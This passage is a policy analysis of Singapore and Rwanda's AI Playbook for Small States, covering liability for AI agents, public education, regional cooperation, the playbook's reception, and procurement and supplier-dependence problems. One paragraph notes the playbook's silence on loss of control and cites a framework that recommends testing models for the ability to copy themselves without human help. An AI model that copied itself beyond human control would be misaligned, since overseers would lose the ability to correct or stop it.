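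In 2023, for example, New Zealand's privacy commissioner published guidelines explaining how the 13 principles of the Privacy Act 2020 apply to AI, from collecting training data to acting on a model's answer. The guidelines explained businesses' existing legal duties without adding new ones. This approach works only in countries that have a privacy law and an office able to explain it.

The second New Zealand box covers the government's own use of AI. In July 2023, the officials who lead public-sector work on digital services, data, information security, procurement and privacy issued joint guidance to help agencies weigh the benefits of generative AI against its risks. New Zealand called the guidance interim and planned to update it as the technology changed, so officials elsewhere should look for the latest version before copying it.

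The main objection to relying on existing law is that it may not reach the people responsible. Suppose a bank in a small state lets an agent from a foreign supplier handle payments, and the agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account. The customer can pursue the bank under consumer law. The bank can recover the money from the supplier only if its contract allows this, and a small bank has little power to demand such a clause. The company that trained the underlying model may be in a third country, out of reach of local courts. Nobody told the agent to make that payment, so rules that depend on intent or carelessness may be hard to apply.

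In Singapore's 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that responsibility is hard to assign when a problem is new. It suggests more flexible laws and perhaps no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame. The playbook omits these ideas.

New laws would not solve the problem of foreign developers either. A country of one million people has little leverage over a large American or Chinese company, because the company would lose little by leaving so small a market. That part of the objection is a reason for small states to act together. The part about agents is a better reason to change the law, although a government can first try holding the agent's deployer responsible.

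Singapore has mostly done this. In October 2026, Teo's ministry said existing guidelines applied to agents while it reviewed the safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The review includes stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). In November, officials warned that people may be liable for what their personal agents do, depending on the circumstances (EconoTimes, *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*). Teo had said in July that the errors and risks of agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

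Existing law is still a sensible place for a small government to start, but the playbook lacks advice on when to go further. One sign would be repeated cases in which people are clearly harmed and can hold nobody responsible.

### Teaching the public

The playbook recommends teaching students to use AI safely, reaching older people through community networks, and running campaigns for the general public about particular harms, such as scams.

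The playbook's example is Malta, and it is mostly about schools. IMDA and Rwanda's ministry report that Malta has put AI ethics into the national curriculum, runs bootcamps and summer schools, and trains teachers. The government also funded an application that uses AI to adapt mathematics lessons to each pupil's ability, which doesn't necessarily teach children about AI. The box gives no ages, hours or results, so another education ministry could borrow the idea but would have to work out its own plan. The example also doesn't help older people, whom the playbook recommends reaching.

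AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, and UNDP later planned an agreement to improve AI literacy in developing countries, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

### Pooling resources and speaking together

At the start of Chapter 4, the playbook acknowledges that small states may find its earlier advice hard to carry out alone. It suggests that these states teach one another, share resources to gain economies of scale, and work together to influence international rules. It recommends starting with Digital FOSS, which has training programmes for officials.

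The AI Playbook for Small States does not explain how governments would share resources. The chapter proposes no arrangements such as negotiating one cloud contract together or paying for a common team of testers. Agreeing on a joint position is also harder than the chapter implies, because members have to negotiate it outside the Forum of Small States (FOSS).

The chapter's example of influence is Slovakia, which, according to the playbook, presided over the adoption of the OECD AI Principles in 2019. The playbook calls them the first intergovernmental document on AI governance. The G20, a group of large economies, drew on them for its own principles that year. In 2024 Slovakia presided over the working group that updated the OECD principles, and the playbook credits the updated text with informing the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Since the summer of 2024, Slovakia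 and India have chaired a partnership between the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental group.

This record shows that a small country can lead such work. It is weaker evidence that Slovakia changed the outcome, because the box mentions no principle Slovakia proposed or dispute it settled. A chair can shape a text by choosing which compromises to put forward, but may also just guide a discussion that larger members dominate.

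Slovakia could take the chair because it was already in the OECD, and its EU membership also gave it a say in European rules. When the playbook appeared, the two organisations had 43 members between them, so most of the forum's 108 members, at least 65, belonged to neither. Those states could still follow Slovakia's method by volunteering to chair technical groups in bodies they do belong to, such as ITU or a regional organisation.

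The two UN boxes are more relevant to poorer members. ITU runs AI for Good with Switzerland and 47 UN bodies as partners. The initiative holds an annual summit and more than 150 webinars a year, and officials can join the webinars without paying for travel. It has also led to work on technical standards.

UNDP assesses how ready countries are for AI and supports local projects, including robots for use in epidemics in Rwanda and automated soil advice for Caribbean farmers. Its fact-checking tool, iVerify, has users in Honduras, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia. iVerify is the closest example to pooling in chapter 4, since several countries use one tool instead of each building its own. The box does not report how much false information iVerify caught, or how quickly.

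### What the text leaves out

The AI Playbook for Small States mentions safety and alignment research only as an item in the list of nine dimensions. It never discusses the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, although the framework it summarises does. In that framework, AI Verify Foundation warns that human ability to control AI must keep pace with risks that include "future catastrophic risks", and recommends testing models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves without human help.

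Dependence on foreign suppliers gets slightly more attention. In its advice on computing, the playbook mentions the greater control that a national data centre offers. The Finnish box praises "strategic autonomy", and Estonia's statement recommends open-source software. But the playbook does not discuss what a government should do if its main supplier raises prices, withdraws a service or goes bankrupt, as Babylon did in Rwanda. Its advice for small firms even relies on help from large technology companies.

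The playbook refers to laws and legal requirements but not to inspections, penalties or complaints. It does not suggest which agency should be in charge of enforcement or how many people that agency would need. Chapter 3 offers tools for evaluation but not for the other stages of AI work that Teo had said the playbook would cover.

There are reasonable grounds for leaving such matters out of a short first guide. The playbook's readers ranged from Switzerland to Timor-Leste. A few companies in large countries build the most advanced models, and a ministry still training its first specialists can do little about how those models behave. Penalties depend on each country's legal system. Members had asked mainly for help with adoption, and an informal forum could agree more easily on examples than on contested risks. The playbook also describes itself as an "initial 'seed' for discussion", to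 be updated.

This defence works best for loss of control, at least in chapter 3, which advises national governments. It is less convincing in chapter 4, because small states would suffer from a serious AI failure wherever it began, and international talks are the one place where they might influence how other countries prevent it. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo similarly described the risks from autonomous agents as crossing national borders.

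The defence hardly applies to dependence on suppliers. A government with few specialists is likely to buy its first AI system from abroad, so it needs advice on contracts before it needs a nine-part framework. In the same speech, Teo warned that reduced access to AI would put smaller countries, including Singapore, at a disadvantage. IMDA now gives companies some of the missing advice in its framework for agents. It advises them to settle each side's obligations in the contract, ask suppliers how they handle data, and keep sensitive information away from agents they can't monitor. A ministry could use the same advice when buying AI for a hospital or tax office.

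## What has been done with the playbook since its launch

Singapore has made the playbook easy to find, and a few outside writers have mentioned it. It is hard to tell whether any government has changed a policy because of it, since officials rarely record which guides they used to make a decision.

### How Singapore has distributed it

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, promoted the playbook at the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, a day after its publication date. He welcomed the Global Digital Compact and said the playbook and training under Digital FOSS would "empower all of us to leverage AI for public good" (Balakrishnan, 2024, *Statement by Minister (FA) Dr Vivian Balakrishnan at the Summit*).

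Three days later, Balakrishnan spoke to the playbook's intended readers at the forum's reception in New York. The speech, *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2024), presents Digital FOSS as a place for small states to exchange ideas, but does not mention the playbook. His national statement to the General Assembly on 28 September, *Transforming the United Nations for Future Generations* (2024), does not mention it either. These omissions suggest that the playbook was a minor item in Singapore's diplomacy even in the week of its launch, but they are weak evidence because both speeches were mainly about international law and the UN.

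On 25 September 2025, Teo announced the Singapore Digital Gateway, a free website that offers the playbook and other resources to foreign policymakers and international organisations. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches Digital Platform to Share Resources with Countries for Inclusive Development* (2025), the site has more than 30 resources in two groups. The AI group includes the playbook, Singapore's national AI strategy, AI Verify and Project Moonshot. The digital government group includes the design of Singpass, the national digital identity system, and open-source tools for making online forms and government websites. MDDI plans to add other subjects, such as cybersecurity and online safety, and to run courses with the World Bank and UNDP.

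Teo told journalists that foreign officials often asked how Singapore had built its digital services, and that the country needed a sustainable way to answer them. According to Roy Choudhury's *Singapore launches gateway to provide countries access to digital resources*, Teo also said that some FOSS members had suggested what to include.

The Gateway shows the playbook to officials who come for other resources, such as the code for a form. It also lists the playbook, a collection from ten countries, among Singapore's own products. MDDI describes the resources as "instrumental in Singapore's digital journey", which is true of Singpass but hardly of the playbook, since it includes other countries' work, such as the use of drones over cane fields in Mauritius. The announcement gives no download figures for the playbook, which had been available for a year by then.

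On 10 October 2025, Singapore mentioned the playbook at the UN again. In *Statement by Ms Charine Yong*, Yong (2025) told the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, that Singapore and Rwanda had launched it the year before. The mention took up half a sentence and named no country that had used the playbook. In the other half, Yong said Singapore was "now developing" the Gateway, although MDDI had announced the Gateway's official launch two weeks earlier.

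### Training for officials

The playbook would be natural teaching material for courses for Digital FOSS members. IMDA launched two such one-week courses in 2023. The Fellowship Programme is for senior officials and for ambassadors and senior diplomats at the UN, and the Executive Programme is for mid-level officials in members' capitals. According to IMDA, the courses cover topics such as cross-border data flows and how small states can improve data protection at home and abroad. Participants also compare practice in their own countries.

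By September 2024, more than 25 countries, about a quarter of the forum's members, had taken part. IMDA does not say how many officials came or name the countries, so it is unclear how many of them also contributed to the playbook.

The first courses took place before the playbook existed. Later courses may have used it, but the evidence is inconclusive. OpenGov Asia (2024) covers the courses and the playbook in the same report without saying that one draws on the other. Yong mentions only that Singapore works with ITU and UNDP to support training for small states.

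Singapore's foreign ministry runs a separate scheme called "FOSS for Good". South-South Galaxy's *Forum of Small States (FOSS) for Good Technical Assistance Package* describes its first courses, in 2022. An online programme on leadership during the pandemic had 27 senior officials from 21 countries, and two courses in Singapore, on schools and digital health, had 28 participants between them. Singapore offered sponsorship to every FOSS member, rich or poor. In his September 2024 statement to the General Assembly, Balakrishnan renewed the scheme and announced a course on leadership and governance in the age of AI.

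That course covers some of the same topics as the playbook, but Balakrishnan did not link the two. Classes of this size train only a few officials in each country. A free document can also reach their colleagues, if someone tells them about it.

### Who has cited it

The first outside mentions of the playbook were mostly summaries. Two law firms wrote them for their clients, Baker McKenzie and Rajah & Tann Asia, whose summary was titled *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*. OpenGov Asia also claimed that the playbook "fosters collaboration and resource-sharing", but the playbook had been out for less than a week, so this can only describe what its compilers hoped for.

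*The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by the doctoral student Pong Soon Wu for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argues that small states can use AI to gain autonomy and influence. They can do this by making themselves hard to replace in the industry, building some capability of their own, and helping to write international rules. Pong mentions the playbook in one sentence, as an example of Singapore's rule-making, and calls it a compilation of AI strategies from FOSS members.

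That description is too generous, since most of the case boxes cover single projects or programmes. Pong also does not discuss whether the advice is good. The commentary therefore shows that the playbook has helped Singapore's reputation, at least with one writer there, but gives little evidence of its value to Fiji or Lesotho. Most of Pong's other examples are rich European countries, such as Switzerland, Finland and Ireland.

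A UNDP brief on digital government in small island developing states (SIDS), a UN category that includes many FOSS members, does not mention the playbook. The omission is revealing because UNDP's technology centre in Singapore produced the brief with support from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At the launch on 6 May 2026, the ministry said in *Opening Remarks at Launch of UNDP Strategic Issues Brief* (2026) that the country was "proud to support this work".

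*Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0* (Narayan, 2026) does not mention the playbook in its body or endnotes. In a short section on AI, Narayan recommends three Singaporean products: the framework for generative AI, the framework for AI agents, and AI Verify. The endnotes cite both frameworks. Narayan drew on 21 assessments of how ready countries and territories were for digital technology, including those of Mauritius, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago, which all appear in the playbook's acknowledgements.

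Narayan may have wanted something more practical than the playbook. The brief recommends "practically oriented tools", and AI Verify has a checklist that a ministry can work through, unlike a paragraph about Malta's schools. AI is also a small part of the brief. Still, the brief's subject, sponsor and intended readers were all close to the playbook's. If the playbook had become a standard reference for small states, the brief is one of the first places one would expect to find it.

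### Evidence that a government acted on it

Neither Singapore's statements nor the UNDP brief mentions a government that changed a law, budget or programme because of the playbook. Such changes may still have happened without appearing in these sources, because a ministry would more likely credit the playbook in a national AI strategy, a budget paper or a parliamentary debate than in a speech at the UN.

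A national policy that resembles the playbook's advice would be weak evidence of the playbook's influence. Bhutan was already drafting a national AI strategy when it submitted its statement for the playbook, so the finished strategy could match the advice without being influenced by it. Fiji's ambassador in Geneva called the playbook "a valuable guide" in a remark printed in the playbook itself, before any ministry could have tried the advice.

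Any effect the playbook had in Trinidad and Tobago would be difficult to separate from the effect of support from UNDP and others. The country now has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence and is developing a national AI framework. UNDP's September 2026 note on the country, *Small States, Big Signals*, describes two years of joint work with the government on AI policy, digital infrastructure and training. In it, UNDP also credits support from the EU and the development bank CAF, but does not mention the playbook.

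Another difficulty is that the playbook is just over two years old. Narayan estimates that building trusted digital institutions and getting the public to use them typically takes a decade or more, while donors usually expect results in two to five years. By now one might hope to see a pilot or a training plan that credits the playbook, but not a transformed public service.

### The promised updates

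IMDA and Rwanda's ministry called the playbook a "living document" that they aimed to update periodically. They invited all Digital FOSS members to keep contributing and gave a web address for contributions. The copy on IMDA's website in May 2026 was still dated 22 September 2024, and a search by title on 6 December 2026 found no revised edition.

Singapore can revise documents quickly, as it did with its framework for AI agents. Yong also told the UN about a second edition of a different playbook, on digital inclusion. Singapore wrote that playbook with UNDP, and it has examples from more than thirty countries.

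The AI playbook may be harder to revise because it depends on governments that have few staff to spare and no duty to contribute. Singapore may also see less need for a new edition now that it can put newer documents beside the old one on the Gateway. Either way, the 2024 text describes Rwanda's nurses using a chatbot in the present tense, which could mislead readers if the nurses have since stopped using it.

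Costa Rica's science ministry, which contributed to the playbook, had already asked in its printed statement for content in several languages and case studies specific to each region. A second edition with a few Pacific and Caribbean cases would partly meet that request, and Narayan's brief already contains several such cases.

### Decisions in contracts and updates

UNDP's later research gives a better idea of what the playbook's advice lacks. In July 2026 it published *Small States, Big Signals*, a longer report than its note of the same title on Trinidad and Tobago. The report draws on workshops, meetings and visits with eleven countries and territories. UNDP found that many of the most important decisions about AI happen outside AI policy, in procurement offices, suppliers' contracts and software updates, and in the informal choices of officials who have no clear guidance. It did not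 rank the countries and territories or propose one set of rules for all of them.

Suppose an island's welfare ministry buys an AI system to decide which families receive relief after a cyclone. The tender determines whether officials may test the system before they pay for it, and the contract determines who is liable if it wrongly rejects a family. A year later, the supplier updates the model, which starts rejecting people without a fixed address. A caseworker also begins pasting applications into a public chatbot to summarise them. Even with a good national AI strategy, the country could have nobody in charge of any of these decisions.

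UNDP concludes that governments should build safeguards into this everyday work instead of adding a separate layer of policy. People UNDP consulted in Trinidad and Tobago pointed out that a ministry can set conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. This complements the playbook's advice to begin with existing laws, because a contract can cover some of what those laws miss.

Narayan suggests that contracts require suppliers to hand over documentation, use open data formats where feasible, and plan for another company to take over. A ministry can also split a large system into parts, with separate contracts for checking identity, applying the eligibility rules, making payments and building the screens that people use. Small local firms can then compete for a part, and the ministry can replace one supplier without losing the whole system.

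Splitting a system up takes more staff time because every tender adds work. Narayan reports that separate tenders for two trial systems in Fiji and Yap, a state of Micronesia, burdened small teams. A ministry also still has to check what it has bought, and most small island states lack the capacity to test AI systems independently.

Narayan also differs from the playbook on where to begin. The playbook starts with specialists, computing power and data, but in many small island states, core services and the registers behind them are still on paper. Narayan wants these governments to set up reliable registers, digital identity and rules for sharing data between ministries first, and to build on them for AI later. This order is more practical for a ministry with paper records.

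### When there are only two suppliers

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state for technology in the Maldives, argues in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that good contract clauses are often of little use to small states because no supplier will sign them. Experts used to equate digital sovereignty with owning the computers, models and data, he observes, but many now equate it with being able to switch suppliers, which assumes that other suppliers exist. A small state that wants a national digital identity system may find only two credible suppliers, and the contract would be tiny for both. Its data may already be in a foreign cloud and impossible to move without interrupting services.

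Shareef separates three kinds of sovereignty: citizens can understand and contest automated decisions, the state can set its own digital policy without a foreign supplier dictating it, and someone in the country can inspect and change the systems that run there. Shareef argues that no government can have all three at once. In Shareef's example, no company sells a biometric identity system that gives every citizen easy access, cannot be used for surveillance, is fully open to inspection and costs less than half a million dollars.

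Shareef thinks AI makes the choice harder because automated surveillance works too fast for a regulator with three staff to follow, and because ministries come to depend on models they can't run themselves. Small states also have less time to hold out for better terms. A minister whose only alternative is no warning system will accept a foreign company's secret cyclone model.

Shareef proposes five requirements for international technical standards, which ITU's study groups could take up between 2027 and 2029. The cyclone relief system shows what each would mean:

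| Requirement | In the cyclone relief system |
|---|---|
| Decision transparency | The system keeps a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and families can see how it used their data |
| Human redress | Every decision comes with an explanation, and a human reviewer has the power to reverse it |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives advance notice of any update that changes who qualifies, and the update undergoes fairness tests |
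| Data residency and escrow | Families' data stays in the country, and a third party holds the model for release under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy |
| Procurement transparency | The supplier lists its sources of training data, its subcontractors and the countries involved |

Governments would begin with a basic level and do more as their capacity grew. Shareef says two of the five are ready now, with open-source code that a very small regulator could use. But standards would not create more specialists, make electricity from diesel cheaper or make small contracts larger, so Shareef wants small states to share technical staff and bargain together through the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission.

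The claim that no government can have all three kinds of sovereignty is stronger than the example supports. The example includes a price limit, so part of the obstacle may be money. If so, joint buying would help, because ten islands together can offer a much larger contract than one. But they would still face the same two suppliers, and a shared system might store one country's data in another, which would conflict with Shareef's fourth requirement unless the members agreed on an exception.

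Some regional cooperation of this kind already exists. Narayan describes how Dominica, Grenada, Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines worked with CARICOM's security agency on a shared cybersecurity plan and a public awareness campaign. Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago have reused the design of a digital travel service. These countries are neighbours with common institutions, while the Forum of Small States is informal and has members on every continent, so it is better suited to comparing experiences than to buying software together.

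Neither Shareef's article nor UNDP's summary of its July report mentions the playbook, so neither is a review of it. The playbook's compilers could reply that they meant it as a "seed" for discussion and that much of this experience came later. That reply is fair on model updates and AI agents, but less so on suppliers, because Babylon had already collapsed. It also becomes weaker with each year without a new edition, unless Digital FOSS members have been having the discussion in private.

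### What Singapore said in 2026

Teo spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the day after UNDP published its report. Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, gave three lessons from Singapore's experience. First, a country needs a few "building blocks": infrastructure, good data and people who can use AI. Second, it needs public trust, which Singapore tries to earn through guidelines, updated laws and work on international testing standards. Third, AI can do a great deal of good, though Teo compared the work involved to "tending a garden" and warned against relying on big announcements.

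Teo mentioned neither the playbook nor small states as a group. But the speech has a similar outline to the playbook, whose first chapter is also about "building blocks" and whose third is about trust. The similarity probably reflects how Singapore's digital agencies usually explain AI policy, and is not evidence that Teo drew on the playbook.

In October, Balakrishnan spoke about small states again at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, reports his argument that small and developing countries must have a part in any global consensus on technology. He was as concerned about companies as about powerful governments. Some technology firms are worth more than some UN member states, and their decisions about who gets access to AI, and with what safeguards, affect countries that have no say in them.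 He recalled that the British and Dutch East India Companies had raised armies and governed territory, but said he hoped today's firms were not the same.

Balakrishnan called for a new compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community. He cited the UN working group on digital security, which Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025, as evidence that agreement is still possible. Chee does not connect these remarks to the playbook.
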